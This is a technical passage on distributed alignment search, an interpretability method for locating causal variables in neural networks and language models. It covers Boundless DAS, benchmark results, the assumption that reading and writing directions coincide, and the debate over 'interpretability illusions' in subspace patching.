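For the hierarchical equality task, Geiger and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks that solved it perfectly. In a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS assigned eight rotated coordinates to each of the two relations, B₁ and B₂, and reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60, and the assignment of neurons to variables closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. DAS scored only 0.57 and 0.50 in the second and third layers, as expected if the network had already combined the two relations by then. These figures are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs and come from the data used to train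 the rotation.

A subspace that works as B₁ could hold the relation "the first pair matches", or it could hold the two objects and leave the comparison to later layers. To find out which, the team trained a second rotation inside the subspace to look for the identity of the first object. Its IIA was about 0.51, no better than chance, so the subspace seems to hold the relation itself.

The same check came out differently in BERT, an early language model. The team fine-tuned BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where the answer depends on whether one word entails the other (as "sitars" entails "instruments") and on whether the sentences contain a negation. DAS found a subspace for entailment with an IIA of 1.00, but a second rotation separated it into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace was therefore a record of the two words, and a perfect score on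 the first test can't distinguish such a record from a variable for entailment itself.

The team also ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance on the equality task. DAS achieved nothing in small networks, but IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Geiger and colleagues conclude that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure, though the results from small networks support this better than those from large ones.

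### Boundless DAS

DAS still requires someone to choose k. For a hidden state with 1,024 coordinates, one should in principle train a separate rotation for every k from 1 to 1,024. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made k learnable too, in a version they call Boundless DAS. It puts the rotated coordinates in order and places movable boundaries among them, so that the coordinates between two boundaries belong to one variable. Gradient descent can't move a sharp boundary, so each coordinate i between boundaries c₁ and c₂ starts with a partial weight,

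mᵢ = σ((i − c₁)/β) × σ((c₂ − i)/β),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The patched coordinate is a mixture, with a share mᵢ from the source and the rest from the base. Training gradually lowers β, which sharpens the boundaries. A coordinate ten places outside a boundary has a weight of about 0.27 when β is 10 and 0.00005 when β is 1. For the final test, the researchers round every weight to 0 or 1.

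They applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and told the model to say yes only if the amount fell within the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms, each of which solves the task perfectly:

| Variable in the algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
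|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| That check, plus whether the amount is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Alpaca apparently checks the limits. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.90 is higher than the model's own accuracy, which can happen when a patch puts the model in a better state than it reached on its own. The alignment used only 5% to 10% of the hidden state for each variable.

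A rotation matrix of this size has 16.8 million entries, so it might have fitted the training examples without finding anything general. The strongest evidence against this is how well the rotations transferred. A rotation trained on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 had an IIA of 0.94 there and 0.95 on the range from $2.51 to $5.51. For the pair of limit checks, IIA was still 0.83 when the researchers added irrelevant text to the prompt, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". They also trained Boundless DAS on a randomly initialised model of the same size, where it reached up to 69%, close to the 66% from always guessing the most frequent label, and dropped to 0% on all the transfer tests. They could even find a subspace in the random model that pushed the output towards the words "dog" and "give".

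### Results on later benchmarks

In 2025, *MIB* compared DAS with other ways of locating a variable in a language model. One alternative learns which neurons to exchange without rotating anything, and another exchanges the whole hidden state at one layer and token position. The table gives IIA in percent for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Whole state |
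|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: letter of the answer | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 77 (100) |
| Multiple choice: position of the answer | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 46 (68) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 53 (62) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 47 (53) |
| Language of a city | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 47 (57) |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the best average in every row, which isn't surprising because it is the only method in the comparison that uses the algorithm's predictions to construct its directions. The scores for cities are also less impressive than they look. Half of those prompts are about a different attribute, so the exchange should not change the answer, and a patch that did nothing would score about 50%, not much below the 58% average for the country.

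*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports improvements on these figures. One team added a nonlinear function to the training of DAS and raised the Llama averages to 84% for continent, 70% for country and 72% for language. It did not improve the result for the carry, where it scored 53%. A larger nonlinear module did no better on the cities. Arad and colleagues warn that nonlinear maps may find variables the model doesn't have. But the function was active only during training, so part of the gain may be because ordinary DAS hadn't found the best subspace.

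Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, and used DAS to follow the calculation through its layers. They gave each hypothesised variable 256 coordinates. Up to layer 4, each of the three numbers had its own accurate subspace. In the middle layers the partial sum X + Y became moderately accurate, and more accurate than X + Z or Y + Z, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can't use Z while handling Y. By layer 11 only the total remained. The total had a perfect score at every layer, but this is a weak result, because exchanging it only requires the patched network to give the source's answer.

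Researchers still apply the method to new questions, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses it to study which pronoun a model uses for a person. But the method doesn't always find the variable researchers are looking for. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the carry in four-digit addition in two versions of a model, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after full post-training. Boundless DAS selected more than half of the hidden state's coordinates in both, but exchanges on new problems gave the exact predicted answer for only 1 of 64 test pairs (1.6%) in the first version and 8 of 64 (12.5%) in the second. The carry differed within every pair, so a patch that did nothing would have scored zero, and the scores are not comparable with those in *MIB*.

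Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search doesn't prove that a variable is absent. Gradient descent may miss the best rotation, or the network may store the variable in a way that no rotation can isolate, which can happen even when the encoding is linear.

### Reading and writing directions

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) states that DAS assumes the hidden state can be rotated into a vector whose consecutive blocks of coordinates encode the variables. This requires the subspaces for different variables to be orthogonal. A low score could therefore mean that the proposed algorithm is wrong, that this assumption is wrong, or both.

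The assumption is easiest to see when k is 1. A general one-dimensional patch has the form

h′ = h + (w·(s − h))v, with w·v = 1.

The *reading direction* w turns the difference between the source state s and the base state h into a single number, and the *writing direction* v sets the direction in which the base state moves. When w·v = 1, reading the patched state with w gives w·h + w·(s − h) = w·s, the source's value.

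Any invertible matrix A gives such a patch, which multiplies both states by A, exchanges the first coordinate and multiplies by A⁻¹. Here w is the first row of A, v is the first column of A⁻¹, and w·v = 1 because AA⁻¹ is the identity. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) define DAS in this wider form in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. In the original and more common form, A is orthogonal, so its inverse is its transpose. The first column of A⁻¹ is then the first row of A, which means that w = v and the patch has to read and write along the same line.

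A network has no obvious reason to respect this. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) contains an example with two hidden units that mix a background signal p with a foreground signal q:

h₁ = 10p + q and h₂ = −p + q.

Raising q by 1 adds 1 to both units, so the writing direction for q is (1, 1). Reading q without picking up any of p requires w = (1/11, 10/11), which makes the two terms in p cancel. The two directions are 39 degrees apart. A patch that used (1, 1) for both reading and writing would read some of the background as foreground, and one that used the direction of w for both would change the background.

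The angle between w and v isn't a fixed fact about the network, however, because the two respond differently to a change of coordinates. If every state h becomes Qh, then a displacement v becomes Qv. To keep giving the same numbers, the reading direction has to become (Qᵀ)⁻¹w, since

((Qᵀ)⁻¹w)·(Qh) = w·h.

*How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* proves an invariance of this kind for the products it uses to measure a network's readout. The general patch therefore carries over to any linear reparametrisation, with the patched state h′ becoming Qh′. But if w and v were equal before the reparametrisation, they usually aren't afterwards.

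A reading direction is a rule that assigns numbers to states, while a writing direction is a movement from one state to another. A vector space has both, but gives no way to say that one is "the same direction" as the other. An inner product does, by matching each movement with the rule "take the inner product with this movement". Setting w = v therefore requires an inner product, and ordinary DAS uses the standard one in the network's existing coordinates. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026), which approaches the question from geometry, starts from the same freedom to reparametrise and similarly concludes that choosing an inner product requires additional principles.

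With more than one coordinate, a patch is defined by the subspace of directions it writes to and the subspace of differences between source and base that it ignores. Together these must make up the whole space without overlapping. DAS always ignores exactly the differences orthogonal to the directions it writes to, but in a plane, a patch that writes along one line could ignore differences along any other line through the origin. For a one-dimensional patch in a space of 4,096 dimensions, DAS has 4,095 free parameters, and the general form has twice as many.

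Exchanging the whole state of a layer involves no such choice, because the patch writes to every direction. It needs no inner product, and its result is the same under any reparametrisation, including a nonlinear one. But in a feed-forward network like the one for equality, the later layers then receive exactly what they would have received from the source, so the network produces the source's output whatever algorithm it implements. The test is more informative in a language model, where a researcher can exchange the state at one token position and leave the other positions unchanged, but it still can't separate two variables stored at the same position.

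Geiger and colleagues' definition of a distributed exchange allows any invertible function, but they used only rotations, partly because other maps are harder to implement efficiently. Lorenz and Tull's more abstract treatment also allows any one-to-one translation that preserves the causal model.

### A shear that changes the verdict

The earlier shear, which sends (a, b) to (a + b, b), is enough to make DAS fail. Suppose a network stores two quantities as the state (a, b) and outputs a + 10b. A sheared copy stores (a + b, b) and uses the weights 1 and 9 in the next layer, so it outputs (a + b) + 9b = a + 10b. The hypothesis is that a is a separate variable that one can exchange without changing b.

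Suppose the base has a = 1 and b = 0, and the source has a = 3 and b = 2. Replacing the base's a with the source's should give a = 3 and b = 0, for an output of 3. DAS can do this in the original network by reading and writing along (1, 0), which changes the state from (1, 0) to (3, 0).

In the sheared network, the base state is still (1, 0) but the source state is (5, 2), so the difference between them is (4, 2). Three possible patches give these results:

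| Reading direction | Writing direction | Patched state | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | (1, −1)/√2 | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | −7 |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The first patch writes only to a, but it reads a + b. The second reads a correctly but also changes b. Only the third gives the right answer, but DAS can't produce it because its read and write directions differ.

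No other rotation helps. A patch along a unit vector r changes the output by (u·r)(r·(s − h)), where u = (1, 9) holds the next layer's weights. The change should equal the difference in a, which is (1, −1)·(s − h). For this to hold for every pair of inputs, (u·r)r must equal (1, −1). So r has to be (1, −1)/√2 or its opposite, but then (u·r)r equals −4 times (1, −1), and the output moves four times too far in the wrong direction.

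The failure depends on the network using both a and b. If it output a alone, the next layer's weights in the sheared copy would be 1 and −1, and the second patch would work perfectly, because its effect on b would not change the output.

A search restricted to rotations can find the variable a in one network and miss it in another that computes the same function. If the relations that matter belong to the function, at least one of these results is wrong. The example exaggerates the practical risk because it requires exact numerical outputs. As the "x₁ and x₂" network showed, a direction that is 20 degrees off can still pass a test that only checks which answer scores highest.

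The choice between rotations and other linear maps affects results in trained models. For each of two tasks, *Parasite Features* compares a one-dimensional rotation-based patch with one that also applies an arbitrary invertible linear map to the first two rotated coordinates. The rotations had weak or inconsistent effects in Pythia-1b and Llama-3.1-8B, while the larger class had strong ones. The paper describes this class as only slightly more expressive than rotations, but for one-dimensional patches it includes every linear patch. Any w and v lie in a common plane, so one can rotate that plane onto the first two coordinates and choose the small map to fit both directions. The experiment therefore in effect compares requiring w = v with letting the two vary freely. The paper argues that the extra successes were spurious, so the narrower search isn't necessarily mistaken when it fails to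 find an effect.

### Where the assumption matters

How much this matters in practice depends on which changes of coordinates an architecture allows. DAS is safest in the residual stream under RMSNorm, where the weights can compensate for rotations but not shears. Some compression methods produce rotated copies of language models. Karasan describes two, QuaRot and SpinQuant, that rotate the residual stream without changing what the full-precision model computes. DAS has the same best possible score on the original and the rotated copy, because rotating the states only changes which rotation DAS has to learn.

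*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) goes further by changing the architecture. It constructs a network that computes the same function but whose residual stream has a different overall scale at each depth. This requires an extra multiplier on the path that carries the stream past each block, which an ordinary transformer doesn't have. The paper treats the construction as sufficient for an argument about function, but doesn't claim that the original architecture could realise it. DAS at a single layer would be unaffected, since uniform scaling preserves orthogonality. A shear of the whole stream would affect DAS, but it would also need additional parts.

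The equality networks are more exposed, because ReLU allows single neurons to be rescaled. Suppose two variables have the orthogonal writing directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Multiplying the first neuron by 10 turns these into (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98, and no rotation can separate them. The perfect score of 1.00 therefore depended partly on the neurons' relative scales after training. Attention heads are even more exposed, because their value vectors can undergo any shear. *MIB* used DAS on the outputs of attention heads in GPT-2 small, so the same caution applies there if the exchange takes place before the output weights are applied.

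Comparisons between networks can have the same problem. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) extends DAS by learning a map for each of two networks and exchanging subspaces between them. The general method allows any invertible map, but the paper's experiments use only rotations with uniform scaling. If one network's states are a sheared copy of the other's, no such map can match them all exactly, so exchanges can fail even though the two networks compute the same function.

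One response is to standardise the coordinates before searching. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes an "interaction basis", computed from a layer's activations and derivatives, that stays the same under invertible linear changes. A simpler option is to whiten the states, transforming them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance over some dataset. Any two linear reparametrisations of a layer then differ only by a rotation, so DAS has the same best score on both. But the dataset now determines the inner product. In the shear example, the search after whitening succeeds on both networks if a and b are uncorrelated in the data, and fails on both if they are correlated.

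If a map A isolates a variable in the original network, then AQ⁻¹ isolates it in the network whose states are Qh. Changing the states from h to Qh is therefore guaranteed to leave a search's best possible score the same if the search is also allowed to use AQ⁻¹. The table applies this rule to the tests above, assuming that the next layer compensates for the change and that each search finds the best map available to it.

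| Test | What it takes for granted | Changes of coordinates that leave its verdict unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of the whole state | Nothing about the space | Every invertible change |
| Exchange of chosen neurons | The division into neurons | Reordering and rescaling neurons, and mixing them within the exchanged group or within the rest |
| Patch with given w and v | A reading and a writing direction | Every invertible linear change, if w and v change with the states |
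| DAS and Boundless DAS | An inner product | Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling |
| Search over all invertible linear maps | That variables are linear | Every invertible linear change |

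## The dispute over illusions in subspace patching

DAS reads and writes along the same direction, but the reading can depend on one component of that direction and the writing on another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that patching along such a direction can make a network behave as if a variable had changed, even though the network never stored the variable there. They called this an interpretability illusion. In 2024 several of DAS's developers published a reply that rejected the label.

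The two groups got nearly the same numbers from the same small language model, and they disagree mainly about what a successful patch is evidence for. Atticus Geiger co-wrote the reply, but Makelov and colleagues also thank Geiger for helping to write parts of the 2023 paper, and *Mechanistic?* (2024) cites a version of that paper with Geiger as a co-author.

### Disconnected and dormant directions

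A patch along a unit vector v can change the output only if the base and source states differ along v and moving a state along v affects the output. Makelov and colleagues noticed that v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions.

A direction is *disconnected* if changing a state along it by any amount doesn't affect the output, as when the direction lies in the null space of the next linear map. A *dormant* direction can affect the output, but the network's states barely vary along it on the task's inputs, so exchanging their components along it between two of those inputs has almost no effect.

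Let d be a disconnected direction along which base and source differ, and let m be a dormant direction orthogonal to it, both of length 1. Now patch along v = (d + m)/√2. Because the two states don't differ along m, the patch reads only their difference along d:

v·(s − h) = d·(s − h)/√2.

It then moves the base state by this amount along v, which gives

h′ = h + ½(d·(s − h))d + ½(d·(s − h))m.

The later layers are affected by the movement along m but not by the movement along d. The size of the effect depends on a difference along d, which the network never uses. Patching along d alone would therefore do nothing, and neither would patching along m alone, because there is no difference along m to copy.

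Makelov and colleagues also prove that the equal mixture of d and m has the largest effect. If v makes an angle α with d, the movement along m is proportional to cos α sin α, which peaks at 45 degrees. A search for the largest effect will therefore tend towards this mixture.

### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues' toy network takes a number x, computes the hidden state h = (x, 0, x), and outputs y = 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The unit h₁ is disconnected, meaning the output does not depend on it. h₂ is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would change the output if it had any other value. The input reaches the output through h₃.

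Suppose the base is x = 1 and the source is x′ = 5, so the two states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Exchanging h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1, which is also 5. For any base and source, the second patch produces the state

((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x),

and the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′.

Both patches copy the source's value perfectly, so interchange intervention accuracy is 100% for each. But the second patch leaves h₃, the unit that carried the input, at its old value. It works by setting h₂ to 2, a value that no input produces.

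### Name positions in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in a trained model, GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. They used a task called indirect object identification, in which the model reads a text such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once.

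Wang and colleagues had earlier traced how GPT-2 Small does this. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 detect where the repeated name stood in the first sentence and add a signal to the residual stream that in effect marks the first or second name as the one to ignore. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use the signal to find the other name and copy it.

The MLP of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads. An MLP is a small feed-forward network inside each layer. In this model, it computes 3,072 neurons from the residual stream and maps them back to 768 numbers. According to Wang and colleagues, the layer 8 MLP contributes very little to the task. The null space of its final map has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the space of neurons, which leaves plenty of room for disconnected directions.

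Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction among the MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream just after layer 8, both at the last word of the prompt. The base and source prompts differed only in the order of the two names, and a successful patch should make the model answer "John". The test prompts used names, objects, places and a sentence template that didn't appear in training.

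They measured success in two ways. The first is the average percentage by which a patch reduces the difference between the two names' *logits*, the raw scores that the model gives possible next words. This difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the names' probabilities. In GPT-2 Small it averages about 3.5 in favour of the correct name, which makes that name roughly 33 times as probable as the other. A reduction of 100% makes the two names equally probable, and a negative value means that the patch increased the difference. The second measure is accuracy, the share of patches after which the model outputs the repeated name.

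The table also splits each learned direction into a part in the null space and a part in the *row space*, which contains every direction orthogonal to the null space. No direction in the residual stream is in the null space of all later components, so Makelov and colleagues used as the null space the directions that have no direct effect on where three of the name-copying heads attend.

| What the patch exchanges | Decrease in logit difference | Accuracy |
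|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching along the learned MLP direction removes almost half of the model's preference for the right name, while patching the whole MLP slightly increases that preference. Most of the direction's effect disappears when its null-space part is removed. The direction's two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the even mix the theory predicts. If the effect is proportional to how far the patch moves the state, these figures imply that about five sixths of the difference measured along the direction was in the null space.

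A larger subspace behaved the same way. DAS found 100 directions in the MLP that together gave a decrease of 62% and an accuracy of 13%. Makelov and colleagues then split each direction into its two parts and patched the 200-dimensional space they span. This space includes the original one, but the patch can no longer turn a difference in one part into movement along the other, and the decrease fell to 17%. In the residual stream, the same step changed the decrease only slightly, from 190% to 200%.

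In their most telling control, they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones of a similar scale, trained a direction on the random layer's neurons, and added the change it produced to the output of the real MLP. The effect was larger than the original 46.7%, so the direction can't be evidence of anything this MLP learned in training.

The control also suggests that such directions are common. Any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream receives the signal as input, so its neurons will vary with the signal whether or not the MLP uses it. Its final map can write in any direction of the residual stream, including the one that later components read. In every such layer, a direction that varies with the signal can therefore be combined with one that affects later components. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this on only two tasks, but it follows from fairly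 weak assumptions about the architecture.

They still recommended subspace patching in the residual stream at the last word, as long as any direction was checked by more than its effect on the output. The residual stream is a bottleneck there, because no earlier component can send information around it at that position. The residual-stream direction also kept most of its effect without its null-space part, and its cosine with the direction that most strongly shifts the name-copying heads' attention was 0.78. Only the four heads that Wang and colleagues had identified wrote name-position information to the residual-stream direction.

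### From patches to edited facts

The second task was recalling facts. In the larger GPT2-XL, Makelov and colleagues patched MLP neurons at the last token of a subject such as "Eiffel Tower" to make the model place it in Rome instead of Paris. For each of 40 pairs of facts, DAS found a direction that strongly pushed the model towards the false answer. The effect disappeared when they used only the row-space part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect.

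This result connects patching to *rank-one editing*, which changes a stored fact by adding a simple matrix to an MLP's weights. Let W be the matrix that maps the neurons back to the residual stream. An edit replaces W with W + abᵀ, so for neuron values h it changes the MLP's output by (b·h)a. A patch along v changes the output by (v·(s − h))Wv. Choosing

a = (v·(s − h))Wv and any b with b·h = 1

makes the two changes identical. Every one-dimensional patch between a given pair of inputs therefore has a matching edit. The edit is permanent and acts on every token, whereas the patch acts on one, but this made a negligible difference to the model's answers in their tests.

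The reverse holds approximately. Makelov and colleagues looked for subspace interventions that imitate edits made by the ROME method (Meng et al., 2022). These interventions set the state's value along a direction to zero instead of copying it from a source, and the direction's length can vary. In layers 20 to 35, the interventions closely matched the edits. Without their null-space part, they achieved less than a thousandth of the possible increase in the new answer's probability.

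This may explain why Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that rank-one editing works even in layers where the fact supposedly isn't stored. If an edit can use a dormant pathway, it can work whether or not the layer stores the fact. Makelov and colleagues don't consider this a fault in the edit, since an edit is supposed to change the model. But it would be a mistake to infer from a successful edit that the layer had stored the fact.

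### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that such directions will be common in MLPs. They regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information, which interpretability methods should be able to discover. Their main argument is that the row-space test also rules out good explanations, and they apply the test to h₃ in the toy network, the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept.

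The output is 2h₂ + h₃, so the row space is the line through (0, 2, 1). The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a row-space part (0, 0.4, 0.2). With x = 1 and x′ = 5, exchanging h₃ gives an output of 5, but patching with the row-space part alone gives 1.8. The accepted direction would be an illusion by the standard applied to GPT-2.

The arithmetic depends on the length of the row-space part, which is about 0.45 here. Makelov and colleagues rescaled such parts to length 1 before patching. Wu and colleagues mention this rescaling in a footnote and expect it to make the drop larger, but in the toy network it removes the drop. The table shows the results for three directions, with and without rescaling. The third, (1, 0, 1)/√2, is the direction in which the network's states differ, and patching along it reproduces the source state exactly.

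| Direction | Patched state | Output | Row-space part, as in the reply | Row-space part at length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), accepted | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, "illusory" | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2, natural | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | 1.4 | 5 |

Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't identify the illusion in the toy network. In their version the illusory direction does best, and all three directions pass when their row-space parts are scaled to length 1. But all three pass because the toy network has only one output. Its row space is therefore a single line, and every row-space part has the same direction once scaled to length 1. The row space of GPT-2's MLP has 768 dimensions, and the unit-length test did separate the two learned directions there, with a fall from 46.7% to 13.5% in one case and from 140.7% to 127.5% in the other.

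The unit-length version is also fairer than the reply suggests. If the later computation is linear, a patch that copies the whole difference between base and source always passes it, however much of that difference is in the null space. The reply's objection applies more directly to the comparison with ROME, where Makelov and colleagues didn't rescale the row-space part.

The states that inputs produce cover only part of the space, and nothing requires this part to be orthogonal to the null space of the next map. A faithful representation may therefore vary partly in directions that the next map sends to zero, so a null-space component alone doesn't show that a direction is spurious. But this argument doesn't explain why exchanging one direction in the MLP works when exchanging all of its neurons fails.

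In their reply, Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. GPT-2 Small solves about 91% of the name problems, and their own work on Alpaca had reached accuracies of around 85%, even under demanding conditions. They therefore consider the 4.2% result a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that the logit measure can exaggerate a patch's effect, since a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing any answer.

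That example is far from what happened in GPT-2, where a 46.7% decrease from a starting logit difference of 3.5 lowers the odds in favour of the right name from about 33:1 to about 6.5:1. Makelov and colleagues also note that circuits usually combine several components, and that three contributions of this size would reliably change the answer. Still, the experiment is a better warning about logit measures than about interchange intervention accuracy, because a researcher who judged the MLP direction by accuracy would have discarded it, but one who judged it by logits might not have.

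Accuracy was much higher in the fact experiment, but Wu and colleagues find its design unacceptable. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. A direction that turns "Paris" into "Rome" for one pair matches an algorithm that returns the source's answer, and it may work for no other pair. This is a serious objection to treating the result as a false discovery of a variable, because no careful user of DAS would have claimed a discovery without testing new examples. It matters less for the argument about editing, because an edit concerns one fact by design, and one successful push towards "Rome" is enough to show that success doesn't locate the fact. Makelov and colleagues didn't test whether these pushes also change related facts, as a proper edit should.

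Wu and colleagues also repeated the search on the name task with 200 training pairs. Accuracy was 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in that layer's MLP neurons, close to the 74.8% and 4.2% found the year before, so the two groups agree on where the model keeps the position information. Within the layer, accuracy was 11% at the input, 48% at the output of the attention block and 69% at the end. The position signal thus arrives mainly through attention, and no single head carried enough of it to score above 0%.

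The two sides differ over what to call an effect that appears only under intervention. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as evidence of "latent causal structure". The term reasonably describes what the patch reveals, since the later layers would respond to movement along the dormant direction. But when researchers attribute an algorithm to a network, they are normally claiming that the network uses it to get its answers on ordinary inputs. The random-weights control is strong evidence against that claim for the MLP direction, and the reply doesn't address this control.

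### A rotation that swaps the two directions

The toy network poses a deeper problem for the word "illusory", and Makelov and colleagues point it out themselves. Describe its hidden state with three new coordinates:

k₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2,
k₂ = (−h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃)/√6,
k₃ = (−h₁ + h₂ + h₃)/√3.

This is a rotation, and in the new coordinates the output is √2k₁ + √3k₃. On an input x, k₁ is x/√2, k₂ is −3x/√6 and k₃ is 0. The "illusory" direction, k₁, now carries the input to the output. The coordinate k₂ is disconnected because it varies but has no effect on the output, and k₃ is dormant because it could affect the output but never varies. The h₃ direction, which was the faithful one, is now a mixture of k₂ and k₃.

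The direction that is faithful in one description is therefore illusory in the other, and vice versa. The network's function is the same in both descriptions, and the rotation preserves the inner product, so neither can be used to choose between them. The distinction between faithful and illusory directions depends on treating h₁, h₂ and h₃ as the network's real parts.

Wu and colleagues use a different rotation, in which the network computes x − x + x. It therefore contains two copies of the input that each have the right effect, plus a third that cancels one of them. Either of the two positive copies can represent the variable x, and causal abstraction gives no reason to prefer one. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP in GPT-2 could likewise contain two subspaces that both carry the name position but cancel each other out. Exchanging the whole MLP would then change both subspaces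 and have no effect, while the learned patch would change only one.

They think this is unlikely for three reasons. First, the same directions appear when the MLP's weights are random. Second, strong signals that cancel almost exactly should be rare. Third, if every MLP between two communicating components contains such a direction, accepting them all as genuine would mean that all these layers take part in the task, whereas most components in known circuits do little.

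Makelov and colleagues reply that real architectures don't allow the rotation. In the toy network, h₃ corresponds to the residual stream, which carries the signal past the MLP, while h₁ and h₂ correspond to the MLP's neurons. Swapping these roles in GPT-2 would require mixing neurons with the residual stream. They object that attention heads mostly handle the text in the prompt while MLPs mostly recall facts, so mixed coordinates would give worse explanations. They grant that if one may mix components freely, calling the MLP direction illusory becomes "much more tenuous".

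The architecture gives this answer some support, although it doesn't make the description in mixed coordinates false. The path around GPT-2's MLP has no weights that could absorb the rotation, so mixed coordinates would require an extra map, as a shear before ReLU does.

The two kinds of evidence against the MLP direction also rest on different assumptions. Splitting the direction into null-space and row-space parts requires an inner product, whereas exchanging the whole MLP requires only that the MLP is a genuine unit of the network. The −8% from the exchange is therefore better evidence than the 13.5% from the split, though it can't rule out cancellation. The exchange also shows that a purely causal test needs some prior division of the network into parts, even when it needs no geometry.

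### Tests in later models

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ran the closest later test in *Whose Effect Is It?*, on 14 language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They treat the effect of exchanging a whole state as the network's own effect at that location, and ask how often DAS produces a larger effect.

The effects of exchanging orthogonal parts of a state add up approximately to the effect of exchanging the whole state. In the 2023 experiment, exchanging the whole MLP activation gave −8% and exchanging one direction gave 46.7%, so the remaining 3,071 directions must together have contributed about −55%. The direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted gave 140.7%, while the whole residual stream gave 123.6%, so the rest contributed about −17%. Exchanging the accepted direction therefore also has a larger effect than exchanging the whole state, though by a much smaller margin.

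Tanyel and Ayvaz explain why training favours such directions. Let Δ be the difference between source and base, and let u be the direction in which the output changes fastest, scaled so that exchanging the whole state has the effect u·Δ. The largest effect of any single direction is then

½(u·Δ + |u||Δ|),

and the direction that achieves it lies halfway between u and Δ. If u and Δ are orthogonal, the whole state has no effect, but the halfway direction still has an effect of ½|u||Δ|. This has the form of the 2023 illusion. At smaller angles the whole state has some effect and the learned direction exaggerates it. Makelov and colleagues had trained DAS to produce the largest possible change in the logit difference, so it had every incentive to find such a direction.

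Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS patches with whole-state patches at 18,221 places in six models of up to about 1 billion parameters. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,630 places, patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, even in combination with one other part of the sentence, but DAS had one at 4,300 of these. Most of these DAS effects were small. The median was 4% of the change from replacing the entire input, though one in ten exceeded 43%. Holding the later attention patterns fixed removed 75% of their total effect, so most of the dormant pathways ran through attention.

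These places are in the residual stream, not among MLP neurons, so the experiment doesn't directly replicate the one from 2023. But it weakens the case for the 2023 advice to avoid the illusion by patching in the residual stream. The residual stream is a bottleneck only for its own position in the text, and a patch at an earlier word can change how much later positions attend to that word. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) relies partly on this advice when it patches in the residual stream.

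The method's other, stronger safeguard is to choose subspaces that are as statistically independent as possible, without using the effect of a patch. An illusory direction would do badly by that standard. If states vary only along the disconnected direction d, their coordinates along d + m and d − m always rise and fall together, so the two are completely dependent.

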